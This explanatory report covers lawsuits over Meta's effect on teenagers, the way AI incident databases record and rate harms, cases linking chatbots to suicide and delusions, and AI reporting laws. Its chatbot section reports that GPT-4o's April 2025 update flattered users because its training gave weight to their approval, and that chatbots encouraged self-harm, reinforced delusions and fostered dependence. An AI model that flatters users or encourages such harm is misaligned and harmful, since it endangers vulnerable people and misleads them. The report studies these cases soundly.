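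Estimates like Ward's depend heavily on how much of a correlation is causal. Suppose 60 per cent of pupils are heavy users, and they are 1.4 times as likely as other pupils to be depressed. If heavy use causes all of that excess, it accounts for 19 per cent of depression cases. If half of the excess arises because depressed pupils go online more, the figure falls to 11 per cent. Ward adjusted for the other influences recorded in the survey, but data collected at one time cannot show whether heavy use or depression came first. His percentages also cover all social media platforms together; in 2024, half of American teenagers used Instagram daily and 73 per cent used YouTube daily.

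Three experts for Meta testified that studies do not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harm. Biedscheid found their approach too restrictive and preferred to weigh all the evidence together, including testimony from teachers and doctors. He also noted that none of the three regularly treated patients. That is a poor reason to discount them on this question, since a doctor sees only children who are already ill. His conclusion did not depend entirely on Ward. He wrote that even without the percentages, features that display popularity and encourage use at all hours would very probably increase anxiety, depression and sleep loss.

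Biedscheid's legal test was also easier to meet than the one scientists usually apply. Under New Mexico law, a cause "need not be the only explanation" for the harm, and Meta was responsible even if the state's children were already unusually vulnerable. Other companies' contributions to the harm did not excuse Meta either, a point on which he drew from a Californian case against makers of lead paint.

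The judge in New Mexico's case against Meta ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund, including $420 million for treatment. The state had asked for a 15-year programme. According to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026), he refused because it would have paid for harms beyond those that exist today, and the fund will run for five years. It will have ended by the time a child develops an eating disorder in 2033. He also rejected the state's request that Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms, but he ordered limits on teenagers' use and on notifications, and safeguards for Meta's AI chatbots.

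### Appeals and settlements

Meta responded to the March verdicts by saying that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Google, which owns YouTube, said YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. In June the Los Angeles trial judge, Carolyn Kuhl, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta filed its appeal in July, and YouTube said it would appeal too, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thought the companies had some strong grounds for appeal. Meta also said it would appeal the August ruling in New Mexico, according to FOX Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

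The next cases led to settlements. A Kentucky school district sued the companies for the cost of dealing with pupils' mental health problems, and the trial was due to begin on 15 June. YouTube, Snap and TikTok settled first, and Meta followed on 21 May (Reuters, *Meta settles first US case over school costs*, 2026). On 18 August a group of states began a trial against Meta in federal court in Oakland. Eight days later the company agreed to settle with 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The judge approved the deal the same day (Law360, *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*).

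Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years under a settlement. It will owe about $5 billion more only if its rivals accept similar terms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta must also stop showing them like counts and remove filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

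The case settled before the jury could decide whether the apps had harmed children across the states. The settlement may still produce better evidence than a verdict would have, because the new measures will change the apps for millions of teenagers at about the same time, and an independent auditor will assess how well the measures work. But Meta is introducing most of them together, so even a clear improvement would not show whether the time limit, the night block or the absence of likes had caused it.

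## AI incident databases and counts that keep changing, 2020 to 2026

Public records of harm from AI consist mostly of collected and sorted news stories. Their totals can change without any new harm, for example when editors find older events, software splits one event into several, or the rules about what counts change.

### From news story to incident record

The AI Incident Database holds reports and incidents. A report is a single source, such as an article or a court filing, and an incident is the editors' short account of the event behind it. When somebody submits a report, an editor checks that the event fits the database's definition of an incident, then searches for an existing record of it. If there is one, the editor attaches the report to it. If not, the editor creates a new incident with a title, a date and a description of about 500 characters, and lists who built the system,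 who used it and who was harmed.

Editors add reports of later developments to the original incident. In Atherton and McGregor's example, a local outlet describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance, and a regulator later investigates. The regulator's notice becomes another report on the same incident, as would a lawsuit, a recall or a corrected number of victims. Editors rewrite the description only if the new information changes the essential event, the harm or the part AI played. They may add a dated note about a later development but don't have to, so a reader may need to read the attached reports to see how the story changed.

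Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, counted 962 incidents in March 2025, with between one and 58 reports each. Only 48 had a report that the editors had tagged as a response, such as a statement from the company responsible. The record therefore seldom includes responses from the organisations best placed to correct a first account. The total had reached 1,460 by mid-2026. Editors add old events as well as new ones and merge duplicate records, so the figures can change even when no new incident has occurred. Atherton and McGregor advise researchers to note the date of the database copy they used.

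### Uncertain dates, causes and severity

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews more than 750 incidents to identify difficulties in cataloguing them. One of its main examples is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The incident has no definite start, because it is unclear when the faulty parts of the algorithm came into use, and no definite end, because many children went into foster care. Editors also had to choose whether to record the whole scandal as one incident or each family's case as a separate one.

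Other facts may be impossible to recover. A company may never have logged what its system did, or may have lost the logs. No one can observe whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Paeth and colleagues expect some of this uncertainty to remain even where the law requires reporting.

In 2024 the database's core method had no formal way of marking such doubts, but an additional classification of technical causes did. Its annotators label each cause "known" or "potential" and save the supporting passage and their reasoning. If an investigation later confirms a suspected software fault, a reviewer can upgrade it from potential to known, or downgrade it if the evidence does not hold up. This gives the cause of an incident a kind of provisional rating but does not grade the harm. By 2024 the scheme covered 188 incidents.

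The editors' standard fields do not include severity. An older classification in the AI Incident Database graded it from negligible to critical, but put harm and near harm in the same grade. "Severe" covered events in which a small number of people "were or were almost gravely injured or killed". If an apparent near miss turned out to have killed someone, its grade would have stayed the same.

### Severity ratings from language models

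The OECD runs a larger collection, with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards by mid-2026. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service groups articles about the same event, and language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. An event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles describe a hazard. Another model rates the event's severity from three leading articles when it enters the monitor.

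The monitor collects articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become separate events. If a chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice and the patient died three weeks later, news of the death would probably create a second entry, and the first would keep the rating it received while the patient was alive.

The third record, the AI Incident Tracker, rates the severity of incidents in the AI Incident Database. It uses the scale in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy*, which has 13 categories of harm and five levels from negligible to catastrophic. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described how a language model summarises the reports and lists the harms, then rates the harms from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to errors. In spot checks, about 20 per cent of incidents had a rating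 one or two points away from a human's, and a two-point error can move an incident from the middle level to the highest. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident timeline* now describes the tool's agreement with expert consensus as comparable to that between two human experts.

The scale has also grown from ten categories in 2025 to 13, adding psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and abuse, and "epistemic harm", which concerns people's ability to tell what is true. The tracker now applies all 13 to the whole database, so an incident from 2021 can receive a psychological harm rating without any new evidence. A chart of severity over time needs to separate such changes from those based on new evidence.

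| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the record | Human editors | Language models | A language model, from the AI Incident Database's reports |
| Severity | Not in the standard record | Rated when the event enters | Rated in 13 categories, on five levels |
| Later reports | Editors attach them to the original incident | Software attaches them for four days | Come through the AI Incident Database |
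| History of changed ratings | No standard rating, but dated copies of the database exist | None described | None described, though the tool saves a reason for each rating |

Anyone who wants to know whether an incident's severity rating has risen must therefore save old copies and compare them.

### Why slow harm rarely enters

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, list six filters between a harm and a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it and make a record that survives. The record then has to reach a person who reports it, the database has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definitions. The losses multiply. If a fatal robotaxi crash had a 90 per cent chance of passing each filter, it would have a 53 per cent chance of passing all six. A slow harm with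 a 50 per cent chance at each would have a 1.6 per cent chance of getting through. (These percentages are illustrative.)

Mengesha and colleagues imagine a credit-scoring model, in a country where few people speak English, that penalises residents of certain postcodes. No resident can afford to sue, no journalist covers the story, and the lender eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern. The harm has no single date or news event, and the borrowers don't know they are victims. Atherton and McGregor let editors date a continuing harm from the earliest documented decision, but this requires that someone documented a decision. The Dutch benefits scandal was also gradual, but its victims were identifiable families and it brought down a government.

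The editors appear to have become stricter about counting society-wide harm as an incident. In 2024 Paeth and colleagues wrote that the database indexed such cases, including a report that YouTube recommended more election-fraud content to people who already doubted an election result. The 2026 guide normally classes aggregate studies as issues. A fall in the number of such incidents recorded could therefore come from the new rule.

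The MIT tracker rates individual incidents, so its ratings have the same gap. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says its scale leaves out harms that build up across many events, such as job losses. Its *Harm Severity* page reported only one incident rated above negligible for direct environmental damage. That figure is better evidence of what newspapers cover as an event than of AI's effect on the environment.

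### Estimating the reports still to come

Some missing reports are only late. Insurers have a standard way to allow for late claims, the chain-ladder method, which assumes that claims from a recent year will grow as those from earlier years did. The table applies this method to one invented type of AI harm as of the end of 2025, with estimates in italics.

| Year of the harm | Reports by the end of the first year | By the end of the second | By the end of the third |
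|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 40 | 60 | 66 |
| 2024 | 44 | 66 | *73* |
| 2025 | 50 | *75* | *82* |

Reports of harm in 2023 grew from 40 to 60 and then to 66, so the growth factors are 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 and 66 ÷ 60 = 1.1. If reports for 2025 grow at the same rate, the 50 received in the first year will become 50 × 1.5 × 1.1, or about 82. The corrected totals for 2023, 2024 and 2025 rise from 66 to 73 to 82, although the latest uncorrected totals of 66, 66 and 50 suggest that harm is declining.

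A new kind of harm has no earlier years from which to calculate the factors, and borrowing them from another harm can be badly misleading. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which also corrects for late reports, found a median delay of one day for deepfake incidents since 2021 and a mean delay of 170 days for self-driving cars. In the invented thyroid program, the first additional fractures came six years after the first doses, but an analyst who used the deepfake pattern would expect almost no late reports. Even the right factors would not help at first, because the count for the first year would be zero and multiplying it by any factor would still give zero.

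The method also fails when reporting speeds up. If journalists in 2025 took only weeks to cover events they would once have covered a year later, the 50 reports might be nearly complete and the estimate of 82 would be far too high.

### More harm, more use or more press attention

Reports of AI incidents rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, according to *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026). The rise could reflect wider use of AI and more press coverage of it. Atherton, one of the database's editors, told Booth that it is partly due to closer press scrutiny.

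The number of reports equals the amount of use multiplied by the harm per use and the share of harm that gets reported. Suppose reports rise by 50 per cent in a year when use doubles and the share reported grows by a fifth. Harm per use is then 1.5 ÷ (2 × 1.2) = 0.625 times its old level, a fall of 37.5 per cent. But total harm is 2 × 0.625 = 1.25 times its old level. The objection would be right about how dangerous each use is, but hospitals would still need enough beds for 25 per cent more victims.

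Use has grown at least this fast. Mengesha and colleagues cite 140 million weekly ChatGPT users in January 2024 and 300 million a year later. Press attention is harder to measure. Reports of AI-generated misinformation and of discrimination fell in 2025, while reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022. Most types of incident should have risen together if a general increase in attention alone explained the growth. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because journalists also move from one topic to another. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* divides coverage into 14 themes and finds that some take a growing share, some take a shrinking share, and others come and go. A shrinking share may mean that a harm has become too common to be reported as news.

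Three 2026 papers propose ways to learn more from such incomplete records. All three come largely from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, so they do not independently support one another.

### Six phases of a harm

Health agencies often have to act on incomplete case counts, and they do so by judging which phase an epidemic has reached. Abraham and colleagues adapt this to AI with six phases:

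1. **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has recorded an incident.
2. **Rare occurrence:** incidents appear now and then.
3. **Rapid expansion, unmitigated:** incidents grow faster than use of the system.
4. **Endemic, unmitigated:** the rate settles at a high level.
5. **Endemic, mitigated:** incidents continue at a lower rate and do less harm.
6. **Rare, mitigated:** controls work and incidents are infrequent.

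The first test was whether statistical methods could identify the phase from news-based records, using 75 self-driving incidents from the AI Incident Database. California provided an unusually good check because companies testing self-driving cars there must report every collision within ten days. From January 2019, the correlation between monthly figures from the database and the state reports was 0.123, so one explained about 1.5 per cent of the variation in the other. The two sources gave the same phase in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. The database showed no incidents in more than half the months, although companies reported at least one collision to the state every month.

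The comparison makes the database look slightly worse than it should, because its series included Teslas under human supervision and incidents outside California, and many of the collisions companies reported were probably too minor for the news. Even so, a regulator with only the news-based count would have had almost no idea which phase the state's collision records showed.

Abraham and colleagues argue that experts can do better by reading the reports behind the counts. They excluded Teslas and picked out three events: Waymo's first incident in 2016, the expansion of its rival Cruise in June 2022, and Cruise's withdrawal after an incident in October 2023. They say these events identify two of the most important shifts in the data. The match is loose, because the nearest shifts in the state's figures came six months before Cruise's expansion and two months before its withdrawal. They had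 also analysed the state's figures beforehand, so a fair test would give the reports to experts who had not seen those figures.

Their second test used 296 deepfake incidents, for which no official record exists. They adjusted the counts for Google searches about deepfakes and for the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The adjusted risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. The result held when they varied the model's settings, but that does not show whether popularity on GitHub is a good measure of use. Their six-phase rules classified the period after March 2022 as "endemic, mitigated", which would lead a government to very different policies than "unmitigated" would. They used their judgement to change the label to "unmitigated" because no outside measure had been shown to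 reduce the underlying risk.

### Harm compared with exposure

Mengesha and colleagues ask more narrowly how harm and exposure changed between two periods, and they assign the answer to one of five classes.

| | Exposure rising | Exposure falling |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm per exposure rising** | Escalating | Concentrating |
| **Harm per exposure falling** | Mitigating | Receding |
| **Either trend too uncertain** | Unclassifiable | Unclassifiable |

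Their main test compared American chatbot conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 2025. They counted a conversation as harmful if the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The total number of conversations tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million, while the number of harmful ones rose by a factor of about 1.7, from 2.4 million to 4 million. The harmful share therefore fell from 60 to 33 per cent, and they classed the trend as "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty in the estimates, they put the probability of "mitigating" at 58.6 per cent, "unclassifiable" at 31.6 per cent and "escalating" at 9.8 per cent.

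Both estimates use the same number of conversations, so the improvement comes entirely from the assumed share of bad replies. That share is based on OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT, which Mengesha and colleagues applied to every chatbot. The estimates would probably still show an improvement if other chatbots did worse than ChatGPT. If a third of the 2025 conversations took place on chatbots that had not improved at all, the harmful share would still have fallen, to about 42 per cent.

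The test also shows that a raw count can reveal little about the number of individual cases. A search of the OECD monitor found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general articles about the problem, the researchers were left with one individual case for 2024 and three for 2025. Two further tests, on cyberattacks and deepfake scams, ended as "unclassifiable" because attackers do not disclose how often they try and many failed attempts go unreported.

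Dividing each year's injuries by that year's users can mislead when injuries take time to appear. Suppose a product has had a million new users every year for a decade, and one in 1,000 suffers an injury that appears a year after use. If the number of new users triples in 2027, analysts will divide that year's 1,000 injuries by three million users, and the product will seem three times safer. The 3,000 injuries among the 2027 users will appear only in 2028. Analysts would have to compare injuries with the number of users in the year the injured people used the product, but for a new harm they may not know how long the delay is.

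### Joining incidents that share a cause

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, ask when an incident is serious enough for an international response. One of the eight criteria they propose groups incidents into a cluster if they share a root cause and occur within a set period. The shared cause may be a technical fault, something the AI system can do, or the setting in which people use it. Assessors then rate the severity of the whole cluster. European banking law has a similar rule for computer failures.

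Gomez and colleagues assessed ten incidents. They found that five qualified for an international response and two for an alert, and they discarded the other three. Treating related cases as a single cluster mattered most for the sexualised images of real people that users made with xAI's AI system Grok, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might rate two or three on a five-level scale, below the four needed for escalation, but the cluster rated four or five. Psychological harm from chatbots also qualified as a cluster.

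These two results depended on the assessors' judgement, and other assessors might have decided differently. The paper reports that neither case reached level four in any single category when the assessors applied the scale's numerical descriptions, because those descriptions fit distress and loss of dignity badly. Both cases scored three in several categories, but the scale has no rule for adding those scores up. The test also covered only ten selected incidents, so it provides little evidence of how often the criteria would raise a false alarm.

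Clustering still requires separate incidents to group. Gomez and colleagues use the term "standing conditions" for harms that continue at a low level across a large population, with no clear start or end. An alarm triggered by the presence of such a harm would never stop. They suggest borrowing from how banks handle fraud. Banks expect a certain level of loss, and managers act when losses exceed it. For AI, developers would first have to agree on categories of harm and then measure them continuously. An unusual rise, or a level above a fixed threshold, would trigger a report. Nobody has tested this approach on AI, and developers hold most of the data needed for it.

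The approach works best when the starting level is acceptable. Children's average blood lead in the United States was already harmful when national measurement began in 1976. It then fell, so an alarm set to detect an increase would not have gone off. A fixed threshold set at the official level of concern would not have helped either, because in the late 1970s that level was more than twice the 1976 average.

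## Chatbots, dependence and self-harm, 2024 to 2026

Companies usually keep transcripts of chatbot conversations, so after a death a family or a court can often read what the chatbot wrote. These transcripts are better evidence than most social media plaintiffs have, but they do not show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Between 2024 and 2026, families and state governments blamed chatbots from two companies for suicides, delusions and a killing. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, revised its public account of the danger several times during this period.

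### The suit against Character.AI

Character.AI is an app where people talk to fictional characters, most of them created by users. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after long and intimate conversations with characters on the app. On 22 October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had recently rehired the founders. She alleged that the app was a defective product and had caused her son's death.

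The defendants argued that the constitutional right to free speech barred all the plaintiff's claims. Judge Anne Conway let most of them proceed in May 2025. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects such as missing age checks, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the app. She was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app had harmed anyone.

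The parties agreed to settle the case in January 2026, before trial, and Garcia ended it on 15 October, three days after Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. She cannot bring the same claims again, and the terms of her settlement are not on the court's docket. Several other families also settled. Editors of an incident record can add that the case settled, but without a finding they cannot change the cause from alleged to established.

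Kentucky's attorney general has also sued Character.ai. A less redacted version of the complaint, made public in October 2026, alleges that in 2025 the app's characters encouraged users to starve and injure themselves. Oberoi (2026), in *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, tried the app and could not reproduce the behaviour. But the company had added safeguards by then, so the test is weak evidence about the 2025 version.

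### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI introduced GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, in May 2024. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. By Sunday 27 April staff could see the problem. They changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

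OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the probable cause. In one stage of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

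A small change in the weight given to user approval can change which reply scores higher. Suppose a user plans to spend his savings on a hopeless invention. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval makes up 30 per cent of the total, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.65 to 0.62, but at 40 per cent the flattering reply does, 0.66 to 0.60.

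Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company had no test for sycophancy, and it released the update because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. The users' approval was poor evidence of safety, because the company had just trained the model to win approval.

Signs of trouble had also appeared before the update. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders received a flood of puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them.

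### Adam Raine and the limits of the update as an explanation

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, 13 days before OpenAI began releasing the GPT-4o update. His parents' suit, filed on 26 August 2025, concerns GPT-4o more broadly.

The parents allege that ChatGPT had become their son's confidant and discussed suicide with him, and that OpenAI had technology that could have stopped the conversations. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the complaint notes that the company already used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material. In October 2025 the parents added an allegation that OpenAI had relaxed the model's instructions on self-harm in May 2024 and again in February 2025. Unlike the April update, those changes came early enough to have affected him. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT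 caused his death. It says that he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Other deaths came after OpenAI had withdrawn the update and restored the previous version. In early August 2025, more than three months later, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. In a lawsuit reported by Fortune (2025), her estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions and helped direct them at her. The update might still have contributed to an early stage of those delusions.

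The families' lawyers say that the danger lay in GPT-4o's general design, including its memory of personal details, its imitation of empathy and its tendency to agree with users. If they are right, the danger existed before the faulty update of 24 April, and most of it remained after OpenAI restored the earlier version within a week. Treating the update as the whole incident would then understate how long the danger lasted. OpenAI did not remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026.

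### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April 2025. Willison (2025), a software developer, called it "relatively thin" but praised the second, published three days later, and compared it to a good report on a service outage. OpenAI described further changes in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), in a post on the day the Raines sued, and in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

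| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI said was wrong | What it did or promised |
|---|---|---|
| 29 April | The update was "overly flattering or agreeable" and could cause distress | Restored the earlier version |
| 2 May | The update could also fuel anger, encourage impulsive acts and reinforce negative emotions, with possible risks to mental health | Promised to treat bad behaviour by a model as a reason to block its release |
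| 4 August | In rare cases GPT-4o had failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency | Added reminders to take breaks and promised better detection |
| 26 August | Safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations | Promised to strengthen them |
| 27 October | A small share of users showed signs of a mental health emergency or of emotional reliance each week | Added tests for both before future releases |

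Between April and May, OpenAI raised the severity of the problem it described from an unpleasant personality to a safety risk, although it did not report any new injuries. In August it also revised the cause, from one faulty update to weaknesses in the model itself. But it described the update more mildly in August than in May, writing only that the model had sometimes said "what sounded nice" instead of what helped. For nuclear accidents, the IAEA recommends stating why each revision was necessary. OpenAI did not do this, so readers had to compare the posts to see what had changed.

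### The same events in the incident databases

The AI Incident Database's editors prefer to date an incident by when the harm happened. Setzer's death therefore belongs in February 2024 and Raine's in April 2025, although the lawsuits that publicised them came about eight months and four and a half months later, respectively. A count of April 2025 incidents made in July 2025 would have missed Raine's death.

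The April update is harder to classify. Because no victim has been identified, it is a hazard on the OECD's scale and probably an "issue" in the AI Incident Database. It would become an incident if somebody traced an injury to the few days it was in use. The suits over GPT-4o could count as one incident with many variants or as dozens of separate incidents.

The database recorded the general trend. Booth reported that incidents in the category that includes "ChatGPT psychosis" rose in 2025. But the database had no standard severity rating, so it could not show how the assessment of GPT-4o changed. OpenAI's posts and the court papers were much more informative about that.

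### A million people a week

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15 per cent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Based on the 800 million weekly users cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, that is about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the other two. The groups overlap, so these figures cannot be added together.

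These numbers show how many distressed people may be using the product, but not how many it has made ill. Many people would be distressed anyway. A US government survey found that about 1.4 per cent of adults had made a suicide plan in 2023. If those plans lasted five or six weeks on average, about 0.15 per cent of adults would be planning suicide in any week. ChatGPT's users are not a sample of American adults, and many people would never tell a chatbot about such plans. Still, a figure of this size would be unsurprising even if ChatGPT had no effect on its users. Distress may also lead people to use chatbots, as it may lead them to use social media.

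The detection method is another source of error. OpenAI warns that it has to accept some false alarms to find rare conversations. Suppose 1,000 of a million users are in danger, and the software flags 900 of them along with one in 1,000 of everyone else. It would flag about 1,900 people, more than half of them in no danger.

To estimate the harm, researchers would also need to know how often ChatGPT replied badly. OpenAI said that its latest update had cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies about self-harm by 65 per cent, but did not give the rate itself. If each of the 1.2 million people received one reply a week, a fall from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent would leave 42,000 of them with a bad reply each week, while a fall from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent would leave 4,200.

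OpenAI did publish scores from tests it had deliberately filled with difficult conversations. In conversations about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, the new GPT-5 model met the company's standard 92 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for the GPT-5 version released that August. These scores cannot replace the missing rate, because the tests were much harder than ordinary use. They do suggest that the August version, which replaced GPT-4o as ChatGPT's default, still had serious weaknesses.

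### Experiments on dependence

The evidence about dependence is stronger than the evidence about suicide or psychosis, because researchers can ethically run experiments on it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk et al., 2025) reports randomised trials with about 3,500 people. The trials varied how strongly a chatbot behaved as though it wanted a relationship, and some participants talked to it daily for four weeks. Participants enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less over time, yet became more attached and more inclined to seek AI companionship. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

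*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) reports a four-week trial that assigned 981 adults to use ChatGPT by text or voice, for different kinds of conversation. Heavier users were lonelier and more emotionally dependent at the end. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not show whether using one was better or worse than using none.

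Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested flattery more directly in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In experiments with 1,604 people, advice that took their side made participants surer they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Participants also rated that advice more highly and were more willing to use the chatbot again. This supports OpenAI's explanation of how thumbs-up ratings can favour a worse model.

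Users' attachment also made GPT-4o harder to withdraw. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

Some chatbots seem to help. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a program built for treatment, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, symptoms had improved more among those who used it than among those on a waiting list. Clinical staff supervised the program, so the result is weak evidence about ChatGPT or Character.AI. Maples and colleagues (2024) studied something closer to ordinary use, surveying 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. About 3 per cent said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. They may be right, but the survey covered only current users, so it could not include anyone who had died.

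### Evidence on delusions

No ethical experiment could test whether a chatbot makes people psychotic, so the evidence on delusions comes from case reports, medical records and transcripts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The journalists had looked for such cases, and nobody knows how many similar crises occurred among people who did not use a chatbot.

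In a study published in 2026, Østergaard and colleagues searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients in Denmark and found 38 whose chatbot use appeared to have had harmful consequences, most often by reinforcing delusions. Other patients had used chatbots to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely. The figure of 38 is probably an undercount, because the search could find only cases where a doctor had learned about the chatbot use and recorded it. However, a patient who is already becoming delusional may bring a chatbot into the delusion, as earlier patients did with radio and television, and the records cannot show how the illness would have developed without the chatbot.

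Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. About one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming an implausible conspiracy. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for this or related harms received more thumbs-up ratings than average. The study did not follow the users to see whether they became ill.

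These studies make it likely that a chatbot's manner can increase users' attachment to it and that its agreement can strengthen some users' false beliefs. None reliably estimates how many suicides or psychotic illnesses chatbots have caused or prevented.

### What the courts have decided by December 2026

The Raine case was among the first of many lawsuits against OpenAI. Fortune reported that in November 2025 the families' lawyers filed suits for six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), issued in February, grouped 12 cases so that one judge could manage them, over the objections of Adam Raine's father and the bank acting for Suzanne Adams's estate. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) put the total at 33 on 1 December. One of the newer cases concerns Mathias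 Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, whose father told KQED that ChatGPT had led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer.

State governments have also sued OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states' main allegation is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were not. A state can win such a claim without proving that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

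| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Can a chatbot app count as a product? | One federal judge said yes, for claims about defects in the app, before any trial |
| Is a chatbot's output protected speech? | The same judge declined to say so at that stage, and the case then settled |
| Did Character.AI cause Sewell Setzer's death? | Never decided |
| Did ChatGPT cause Adam Raine's death? | Alleged by his parents and denied by OpenAI |
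| Did ChatGPT contribute to the killing of Suzanne Adams? | Alleged; a federal judge has let a related case run alongside the state one |
| Did OpenAI mislead the public about safety? | Alleged by nine states |

Moen found no ruling by late October holding a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, and the families' cases were still pending in December. Jurors had already found Meta and YouTube liable for harming a young user, but no jury has yet had to decide whether a chatbot company is liable for harming one of its users. The transcripts will help jurors decide what ChatGPT told each person and whether OpenAI should have stepped in. To decide what caused a death, they will also need evidence about the rest of that person's life.

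## AI reporting laws and their deadlines, 2024 to 2026

When Adam Raine died in April 2025, neither the European Union nor California had a general AI reporting law in force, so OpenAI had no duty under such a law to report his death to a government. Since then, the EU, California and New York have each set rules that require some AI companies to report some events to the authorities. The deadlines are short, between 24 hours and 15 days, but they start only when a company learns of an event, so none applies while a harm goes unnoticed.

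| Rules | Who must report | First report due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of "high-risk" AI systems | 2, 10 or 15 days | Tied to high-risk rules that the EU has moved to postpone |
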